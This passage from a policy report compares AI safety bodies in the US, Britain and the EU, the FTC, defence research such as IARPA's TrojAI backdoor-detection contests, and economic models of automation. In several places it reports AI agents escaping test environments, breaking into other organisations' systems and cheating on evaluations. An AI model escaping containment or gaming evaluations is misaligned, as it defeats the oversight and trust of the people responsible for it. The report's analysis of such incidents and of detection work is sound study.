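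Even the centre's work on China has narrowed. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the party, asked Lutnick why recent evaluations had left this out. In the same letter, he demanded the reasons for the pause in publication and the changes of leadership (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

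The centre has had more freedom to publish guidance on methods. In October it issued advice with the NSA and other agencies on preparing for AI incidents (NSA, 2026). According to NIST's publications list, the centre's version covers incidents during model training and evaluation. OpenAI's agents had escaped control during such work in July, so the centre is addressing a problem close to loss of control, although its mandate does not name it. The centre's research blog has also discussed AI agents that cheat on evaluations. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives someone attempting a task, such as making a weapon. The comment period in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) runs until 22 February 2027.

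Such guides may slowly have an effect if companies and other testers adopt their methods. They do not establish whether a particular model is safe to release.

### The American and British bodies compared

The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American centre's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The figures differ because only Transformer counts a loan to the American centre. Congress provides the centre with $10 million a year, and the centre has also borrowed $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. Transformer adds half of the loan to this year's budget, for a total of $15 million.

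British budget ÷ US budget without the loan = $86 million ÷ $10 million = 8.6

British budget ÷ US budget with the loan = $86 million ÷ $15 million = 5.7

The $86 million is the British institute's £66 million, converted at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. Both published ratios are therefore about right. The larger ratio is the better guide to the long term because the loan runs out.

| | US centre | British institute |
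|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus $5 million from a two-year loan | £66 million (about $86 million) |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British total | More than 100 technical staff |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Weaknesses credited to it in company documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
| Link to the head of government | Informal reporting to a White House office since autumn 2026 | Vice-chair also advises the prime minister |
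| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Two directors |

Money could explain some of the difference in findings, since more testers with more computing power should find more weaknesses. The British institute has nearly six times the budget and a little over three times the staff, so it can spend perhaps 70 or 80 per cent more per employee, including on computing power and outside research.

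OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents alongside new models to describe their risks and tests. Transformer found that these documents list several weaknesses credited to the British institute but none credited to the American centre. This count may be incomplete, because the centre may have reported some weaknesses privately or under classification. It has found weaknesses before, and in 2025 it shared the credit for the disguising method that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards.

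A larger budget would probably not have changed the decisions on Mythos and Fable. The centre had already tested the model, and more tests would not have given Fall a stronger position among cabinet secretaries and presidential advisers. Legal powers do not explain why the two bodies differ, because neither has any. Congress has considered bills that would give the American centre a legal basis, which would at least make it harder for an administration to sideline it.

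Access to leaders is a better explanation. Before the recent changes, a finding from the American centre had to pass through NIST and Commerce Secretary Lutnick to reach the president, and Lutnick seems to have had limited influence in June. In Britain, Leung could take a finding straight to the prime minister. The British institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director, which gave officials who already trusted that person a reason to listen to the institute.

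Party politics matters too. A Conservative prime minister founded the British institute, and Labour kept it and gave it more to do. The US centre began as a Biden project, and within five months of taking office the new administration had publicly linked its original purpose with censorship. Researchers hired under Biden then had to earn the trust of officials who had campaigned against him, while the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, a leading safety-minded company, made experience there a liability.

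The comparison may make Britain look better than it should, because the British institute has never faced a decision like the one on Mythos and Fable. Billions of dollars depended on whether Anthropic could sell its best models, so the treasury secretary, the chief of staff and business leaders all had reasons to get involved. British ministers have mostly used the institute's findings to warn people and to call for international agreements, neither of which stops a large British company from selling its main product. Ministers might stop trusting the institute if one of its test results did that.

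## What can they do in regulators and defence agencies?

A regulator can order a company to hand over documents, fine it for refusing and sometimes take its product off the market. The British and American testing bodies have none of these powers. A safety researcher at a regulator may therefore be able to change what a company has to do, if the law covers the danger. The EU's AI Office has some of the widest powers over frontier models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up in 2024 to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

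### Who works at the EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit tries to prevent large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The safety community treats it as a promising place to work, and 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office* lists the office among the organisations where a job could help the arrival of very capable AI go well.

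The unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Other early recruits included Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The post of unit head stayed empty until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The office later filled its other senior vacancy, lead scientific advisor, with the Oxford academic Alessandro Abate (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

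The office hires most of its specialists as contract agents, who are temporary staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 such posts for 2027, if the budget allows. It asked for people who know model evaluation, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and alignment, and for expertise in risks such as loss of control. Few public employers have described an AI safety researcher so exactly. Applicants must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and pass a general test for contract staff. They start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total.

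These conditions rule out many good candidates. Transformer reported in 2025 that salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, and that hiring took so many months that some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two people left the office for the British institute that year. The six-year limit also forces specialists out once they know the office's procedures well, which gives them less reason to learn them. But qualified Europeans are scarce, so any who do apply have a larger counterfactual effect.

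### Outsiders who drafted the code

The AI Act puts special duties on companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Companies that make the most capable of these models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers that could affect the whole EU. The Act describes these duties in broad terms, and a code of practice supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the law.

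In September 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, to turn comments from nearly 1,000 participants into successive drafts (biographies in IEU Monitoring, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns about catastrophic risk, chaired the group on technical safeguards. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had co-founded the British institute while advising a cabinet minister. Alexander Zacherl, who had helped to build that institute's technical team, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the group on how companies manage risk internally.

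These people could influence a regulator unusually directly without joining its staff, because they wrote the text of the code. The code came out on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires companies to assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign.

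The AI Act's preamble already mentioned problems of control and of alignment with human intentions, so even without safety specialists, other drafters would probably have included loss of control in some form. The specialists are more likely to have affected the details, such as what a company must test and when it must test again.

Companies influenced those details too. The AI Office had planned separate workshops between the chairs and the model makers, reasoning that the code applied mainly to the model makers. In April 2025, Euronews reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. The US government also objected to the code in a letter to the Commission. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the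 Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Industry groups called the code too restrictive, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Complaints from both sides do not prove that the drafters got the balance right. The published drafts show which requirements were dropped, but not who asked for each change or which changes the chairs prevented. The code also relies heavily on companies' own accounts of their conduct. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three advocacy groups pointed this out in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 and asked the EU to build up its ability to check those accounts.

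### A panel that can raise the alarm

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Safety researchers are well represented on it. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge and has spent much of his career on catastrophic risks from technology. The Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who each co-founded a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. It also includes Bengio, Anderljung and two others who had chaired or vice-chaired working groups on the code.

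artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes two powers the panel has beyond giving advice. By a simple majority, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a specific risk at EU level, and the office can then use its powers to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company, though the office may refuse. Because an alert needs about 30 experts to agree, one member can't send one over a personal fixation, but the rule could also delay a warning about a danger that specialists dispute.

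Members serve for two years and keep their ordinary jobs. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one while serving, and they must publish their interests, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. These rules address the most obvious financial conflicts. Members must also keep what they learn confidential, so one who thinks the office has ignored a warning cannot simply publish the evidence.

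On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, self-improving AI, and whether people can still monitor the most advanced models. That month the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, some about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The overlap is only weak evidence that safety specialists helped choose the questions. Any competent regulator would have asked about monitoring after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers that summer, and nobody has published the drafts, which might show who contributed.

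### What the office can now enforce

The AI Office's main powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and can appoint members of the scientific panel to do so. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model from the European market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes another option, in which a company offers to fix a problem and the Commission makes that promise legally binding.

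The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same limit to companies that withhold information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one for them. The British institute waited 17 days in September to regain access to new models. A company that refused the AI Office in the same way would risk a fine, which Christoph estimates could exceed €9 billion for Alphabet.

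The office began to use these powers quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to model makers, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. In October, after incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had got out of test environments, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, though a spokesperson would say only that it was still assessing their replies.

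The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly. Lawyers had already disputed this in October (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). An embedded researcher can explain why a model may be dangerous months before anyone outside the company uses it. That might persuade colleagues to open a case, but the EU's Court of Justice would decide whether a fine could stand, and its ruling would depend on the exemption rather than the researcher's technical analysis.

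The office may also have too few people to use all its powers. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff should supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than the whole office employs now. If 40 safety staff have to answer companies' letters, run evaluations and prepare cases for court, they will have little time to look for dangers nobody has reported.

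### Consumer protection in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has no AI law comparable to the EU's to enforce. It is investigating AI companies under its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. By mid-October, the FTC had ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to produce documents about recent safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*; CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety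 probe*).

A consumer-protection agency such as the FTC can address many AI safety problems by acting on what companies say. If a company tells customers that it tests its agents in sealed environments, and its internal records show that staff knew the environments were not sealed, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. It can also act against an unfair practice when the company has said nothing false, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. People whose data an escaped agent exposed on another company's website would have a strong argument that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury.

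The same legal tests leave out much of what worries safety researchers. A company is not being deceptive if it openly warns that its models might escape human control. Loss of control might count as a "likely" injury, but the FTC would struggle to prove this because experts disagree so much about its probability. The agency also has no general power to require testing before a model is released. It usually investigates after something has gone wrong and then seeks an order about future conduct, which is a poor remedy for a one-off catastrophe.

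No public evidence shows that any AI safety researcher works on the FTC's investigations or persuaded the agency to begin them. Such a person could still be useful, because the value of a document demand depends on its wording. A lawyer might ask for a company's monitoring policy, which could be well written without showing what the company does in practice. Someone who knew how companies supervise AI agents would ask how many of the transcripts flagged by an automated monitor had been read by a person.

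### Jason Matheny's route through government

Neither regulator has much to do with military AI. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and consumer protection doesn't extend to the Pentagon. A safety researcher who wants to influence military systems has to work with the agencies that buy or study them. Jason Matheny has gone further in this work than almost anyone else from the field.

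Matheny published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction, and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research group that helped start the academic study of such risks. In 2009 Matheny joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds speculative research for US intelligence agencies much as DARPA does for the military. Matheny managed a forecasting tournament there that tested how well groups of volunteers could predict world events, and was IARPA's director from 2015 to 2018.

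While director of IARPA, Matheny described questions about misuse that staff had to answer before the agency funded a new programme. One was whether the agency would regret having developed the technology if somebody stole it. This is a good example of an insider adding safety questions to an existing procedure. There is no public list of programmes that the questions stopped or changed, so their effect is unknown.

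In 2019 Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. CSET studied AI and national security for policymakers, and several of its staff later took government jobs. Matheny moved to the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. In July 2022 he became president of RAND, which does much of its research for the US government.

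American controls on chip exports show why the influence of such a career is hard to measure. CSET's researchers had argued for limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. In October 2022, three months after Matheny left the White House, the Biden administration imposed broad limits on sales of both that equipment and advanced chips. Matheny and former CSET colleagues may well have made these limits easier to adopt. But many security officials wanted to slow China's military for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe, and the discussions that would show who persuaded whom are not public.

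A year later Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Critics complained much as they had about the Horizon fellows. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so anything RAND contributed had legal force for only about fifteen months.

Matheny's career is also a poor guide to what most people can expect. Someone who joined an intelligence agency with the same aims and spent fifteen years in a middle-ranking post would leave almost no public trace, so counting famous successes cannot show how common that outcome is.

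### Searching models for hidden triggers

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started in 2019, shows what a research manager with a budget can do. It aimed to detect "Trojans", hidden rules that an attacker plants in an AI model during training. For example, a model might correctly identify every stop sign except those with a certain yellow sticker, which it misidentifies as speed limit signs. Ordinary testing would miss this, because testers would have no reason to try the sticker.

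The programme worked as a series of contests. Its organisers produced large collections of models, some with Trojans, and research teams wrote software to detect which ones had them. NIST ran that software on models the teams had not seen and scored the answers. The contests began with image classifiers and later moved to other kinds of AI, including language models.

Researchers relied mainly on two approaches. In weight analysis, a detector looks for telltale patterns in the numbers that make up the model. In trigger inversion, it tries to reconstruct the sticker by searching for an input that makes the model suddenly change its answer. IARPA's final report, published in 2026, describes both as foundations for the field but lists unsolved problems. One is that ordinary models can have "natural" Trojans, triggers that nobody planted, which makes it harder to tell an attack from an accident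 of training.

Safety researchers care about this because a misaligned model might also behave well until particular conditions arise. The TrojAI teams could practise on thousands of models in which the organisers had planted Trojans, but nobody has a comparable collection of models known to have developed secret aims on their own. Such a model may also have no single trigger to find. The programme is therefore only a useful first step. No public record links any of its detectors to a decision to repair or reject a weapon.

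Like Matheny, Jeff Alstott, the programme's first manager, later worked at the White House and RAND. Their careers are some evidence that research agencies can train people for more senior posts, but they do not show what either of them changed in those posts.

### Secrecy, missions and contracts

Work inside a defence or intelligence agency usually requires a security clearance, which can take many months to get and is generally closed to foreigners. A researcher who finds that a model fails in a classified system may be unable to describe the failure to the people best placed to explain it, most of whom work at companies and universities. The researcher also cannot warn a hospital that uses the same model. Former employees may need official approval before they publish anything about their work. This secrecy also hides the evidence others would need to judge whether the job was worthwhile.

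In defence agencies, which safety arguments are heard depends on military aims. A commander has strong reason to listen to a researcher who can show that a targeting system confuses ambulances with troop carriers, because that flaw makes it a bad weapon. The commander has less reason to listen if the researcher argues that the system works well but will make both sides decide too fast in a crisis. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made this second kind of argument harder to win by treating slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Researchers who join a defence agency because they worry about escalation and concentrated power may end up making weapons more reliable without reducing either danger.

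Procurement rules determine when anyone can intervene. A contract sets out what the supplier must deliver and which tests the product must pass. A researcher who joins after the signing can recommend another test, but the agency may have to pay for it, and the supplier may refuse to reveal how it trained the model. A researcher who helps write the requirements can ask for that information while several companies are still competing for the work. In defence, researchers may therefore have more influence by drafting the test plan than by reading the results.

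A Pentagon directive already requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and a safety researcher could tell them how the models fail. The directive covers weapons, however, so software that only advises a commander can escape this review. In May 2025 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the department's independent weapons testing office by about half, which leaves fewer colleagues who can act on a safety researcher's findings.

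### Does safety expertise lower the standard?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think the AI safety community is part of the problem. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, mentioned earlier, makes the charge of "safety revisionism". They defend risk thresholds, which set how much danger a society will accept from a technology and date back to Cold War nuclear engineering. In civil aviation, for instance, designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic system failure per billion flight hours.

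Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for frontier models. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own judgements, in which losing an arms race or suffering an AI takeover counts for so much that everyday failures seem tolerable. An engineer asks how often a system will fail in use and what happens when it does. An AI developer may answer that the model passed red-teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave. This result is useful, but it does not give a failure rate, and an official who accepts it as a substitute unintentionally lowers the standard.

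The usual reply is that armies will build AI weapons with or without safety researchers' help, so it is better to involve someone who knows how the models fail. This is persuasive when the money has been spent, the system is on its way to the troops and a researcher can still show that it breaks down in bad weather. It is much less persuasive when the project might not go ahead. If officials would have rejected a system without an expert's approval, and a safety researcher's approval gets it through, the researcher has helped to create the risk, even if they meant well.

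The two positions overlap. Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet the same standards as other dangerous systems, and they do not argue that the military should do without expertise. A researcher who accepted those standards and explained why a frontier model could not yet meet them would be doing what Khlaaf and West ask. The two sides mainly disagree over who should decide how much risk is acceptable. There is no public evidence of an embedded safety researcher raising or lowering a military threshold, so neither side can cite a track record.

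### How much dissent the Pentagon tolerates

Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled in early 2026 because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human control. Hegseth responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on the United States.

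This was a dispute with a supplier over contract terms, so it is weak evidence of how the Pentagon treats its own staff. A department may refuse to let a company veto its operations and still listen when an employee reports that a model is unreliable. But employees could see the harm that objecting did to Anthropic. The company had lawyers, other customers and the means to fight in court, while a civil servant or a fellow on a one-year placement has none of these and can lose a clearance. Staff who report illegal conduct to an inspector general or to Congress have some legal protection, but there is very little for those who think a lawful programme is unwise.

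OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's decision, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI out of the military. This supports the claim that the work will go ahead anyway. A researcher who resigned over the same two limits would probably be easier to replace than Anthropic was, unless no one else in the office understood why the model was failing.

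## Can universities and economics departments cover the futures that safety research neglects?

A university can give a safety researcher colleagues who understand the parts of society that AI may disrupt, and the freedom to criticise governments and companies in print, which few civil servants have. It lacks a regulator's power to inspect a bank or order a company to withdraw a model. Economics departments are an obvious choice because several of the neglected futures concern jobs, taxes and the ownership of wealth.

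Economists know a lot about how new machines affect wages, who gains when a technology needs expensive equipment, and what a government can tax. But they usually test their ideas on past data, while safety researchers have spent years studying unprecedented futures in which AI replaces most human work or kills a large part of humanity.

### When automation raises or lowers wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) combines the two kinds of knowledge. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task a human can. The paper treats work as a collection of small tasks. Machines do the simpler ones first and take on more complex ones as technology improves. Wages depend on how fast this automation proceeds compared with the growth of capital, which here means the stock of machines and computers.

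Suppose there are L workers and K units of capital. A unit of capital does an automated task as well as a worker does, but only workers can do the other tasks. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and A is general productivity, output Y is

Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0.5, tasks depend on each other, much as a restaurant with too few waiters gains little from extra cooks. The formula simplifies when σ = 0.5 and A = 1. The wage w is the output that one more worker would add.

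Y = 1 ÷ [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L]

w = Y² × (1−Φ)²/L²

These two formulas hold while Φ is below K/(K+L). Above that point there is too little capital to do all the automated tasks, so workers do some of them too, and each worker earns 1, the same as a unit of capital. The table uses invented numbers, with L = 1 throughout and workers starting with 60 per cent of all income.

| | Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
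|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 67% | 6 | 5.4 | 3.24 | 60% |
| More automation, same capital | 80% | 6 | 6.8 | 1.86 | 27% |
| Capital grows by half | 80% | 9 | 9 | 3.24 | 36% |
| Capital quadruples | 80% | 24 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Full automation | 100% | 24 | 25 | 1 | 4% |

In the second row, automation raises output by 26 per cent but cuts the wage by 43 per cent, because workers crowd into the few tasks that machines can't do. If capital grows by half, the wage recovers, and if capital quadruples, workers become much richer than at the start. Under full automation, the wage falls to 1 even though output is higher than ever. More capital no longer raises the wage, because machines can do everything that workers can.

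Wages may instead rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. AI could also raise general productivity, which the table holds fixed, and Korinek and Suh find that this may benefit workers as well as owners. But resources in fixed supply, such as land, could worsen the fall in wages.

The answer therefore depends on whether human abilities have a limit that AI can reach, and on how soon it could do so. Economists have no special knowledge of that, so they need people who study AI. But an AI researcher who doesn't know the model might assume that wages must fall as soon as machines do most tasks, though the fourth row of the table shows that they don't have to.

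### Taxes and power

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar but more detailed model to describe three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In 2030, GDP is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent higher in the substantial one and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in the remaining cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher. The 34 per cent figure could be too optimistic, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

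Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent in the extreme scenario. If GDP without AI would have been 100, total income from work barely changes:

income from work without AI = 60% × 100 = 60

income from work in the extreme scenario = 45% × 132 = 59.4

All the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises from 40 to about 73. A treasury that relies on taxing wages would collect no more from an economy a third larger and have many more unemployed people to support. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, both at the University of Virginia, argue that governments should preserve their fiscal capacity for this situation, according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* uses a system of AI agents to compare 24 labour, welfare and tax policies. It favours a negative income tax, under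 which the state tops up low incomes. That may be good policy, but AI developers have a large financial interest in how governments pay for it.

Economists have so far said less about who would hold power. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* leaves out catastrophic risks. It also leaves out political economy, so it cannot address the worry behind gradual disempowerment, that people whose work is no longer needed would lose their political influence. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists decision-making power and safety risks among nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, but these are still mostly open questions.

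### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and co-author of the three scenarios, had dealt with catastrophe more directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but also has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

10% of a year's consumption > 1% × the value of a year of life

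If people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption, the gain from using AI is larger than the expected loss. Jones starts with a ratio of 6. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises, and they should stop using AI when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption in economics, the value reaches 10 after 40 years. By then the chance that AI has killed everyone is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. If people tire of consumption somewhat faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, when that chance is just over 4 per cent.

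Few safety researchers would have thought to ask about the satisfaction people get from consumption, but it changes the acceptable risk from one in three to less than one in twenty. Jones had to assume a yearly risk of 1 per cent. If safety researchers could show that it was 2 per cent, people who valued a year of life at 6 should never start.

### People who worked in both fields

Anton Korinek's early research was on financial crises. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that he turned to AI in 2015 and told his future colleagues at the University of Virginia about the change before he joined them, and that they were supportive. He now co-directs the university's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which runs workshops where staff and students from every field work out what rapid AI progress would mean for their subject.

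Korinek is an established expert who took up AI, a route that earlier looked like a strong alternative to placing a safety researcher. He still relied on people from the safety field. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* lists the Centre for the Governance of AI as an author affiliation, and Korinek and Suh thank Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could take off, for comments. Korinek and Davidson have since written a paper together.

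Philip Trammell came closer to embedding. He worked on economics at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre with close ties to effective altruism, and later moved to Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. With Korinek he wrote a survey of economic growth under transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Korinek and colleagues build on that survey and compare their extreme scenario with Davidson's work and with *AI 2027*, a widely read story about a possible AI takeover. Ideas from the safety field helped set the upper end of what these economists considered, but their model includes only the growth and automation, not the takeover.

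The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation, has given the subject standing among economists. Korinek, Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson organised a two-day workshop at Stanford in September 2025, with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation (NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025*). The workshop led to a book, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), with sixteen studies on topics including job losses, the concentration of power and threats to humanity's existence.

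### What reached central banks and finance ministries

In July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, named Jones as one of three leaders of a task force on productivity and jobs, whose findings are meant to inform the Fed's policy judgements. At the task force's conference on 16 November, the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said staff had begun to model three possible futures. EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026) describes them. In one, workers and owners of capital share the gains from AI. In another, growth is high but displaced workers struggle to find new jobs. In the third, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall and unemployment rises. Warsh said the scenarios were illustrations and not forecasts.

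*Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Warsh spent more time on the dangers of AI than he had in earlier speeches. Jones may have influenced this. The Fed's second scenario also resembles his paper with Korinek from two months earlier, in which displaced office workers take time to find other jobs. But slow job searches are a standard part of labour economics, so Fed staff could easily have thought of them without Jones.

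None of the three scenarios includes a collapse in wages under full automation, or a loss of control. In the Fed's downside case, AI achieves too little. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) went further, drawing on 26 RAND policy exercises about severe economic disruption from AI. Participants considered what governments would need if economic stability, public trust and technical control over AI might all break down. The Fed may still consider such outcomes, since its task force has not reported. As of 21 November, the task force had not settled who would gain from AI or how widely it would change employment, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026).

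Central bank economists are also studying transformative AI without waiting for a placement. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, finds that large-scale automation could limit itself. As more of the economy's output goes into investment, the consumer market shrinks, and AI developers may earn too little to keep innovating. Korinek, by contrast, told Cole that full automation of AI research might cause an explosion in growth within as little as three years. Safety researchers often rely on forecasts of very fast growth, so they benefit when economists look for what could stop it.

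There is less evidence that this research has influenced finance ministries. The Joint Vienna Institute's October 2024 lecture slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, present Korinek and Suh's scenarios. The institute trains officials from central banks and finance ministries, so some of these officials have probably heard that wages could collapse. No ministry has publicly credited the research with a change to a revenue forecast or a tax.

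### Professors on leave

Jones was on leave at Anthropic when the Fed appointed him. The task force's other two leaders were Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. In *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs*, Warnock, Warren and colleagues (2026) objected that all three had financial ties to the AI industry. The six senators asked Warsh to add people without such ties who could speak for workers. Warsh had already told one of the senators that the task force included an academic, meaning Jones. Anthropic said that Jones serves as an independent expert.

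Korinek now leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, also on leave from his university, and Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago has gone to Google. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that these companies offer better pay, computing power and data that outsiders can't get. The data may be less useful than it sounds, because records of how people use a chatbot won't show whether an AI agent is about to replace a worker, according to Pamela Mishkin, who used to lead economic research at OpenAI.

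Academics lose some freedom when they join a company. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new technology employers would not let them publish. Carson did not name the companies, so nobody can check this, and he chairs a political fundraising group that Anthropic supports. Anthropic has published unwelcome possibilities under its own name, including mass unemployment in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The paper openly excludes catastrophic risks, and there is no evidence that Anthropic asked for this.

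AI companies can affect people who never join them. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, said that most researchers on his old floor at MIT thought they might work for Anthropic one day, and that this can narrow what they study and recommend. Anthropic has also pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic impact, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). A university economist who receives some of that money would be free to criticise Anthropic, but might hesitate for fear of losing future grants.

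### What academic careers reward

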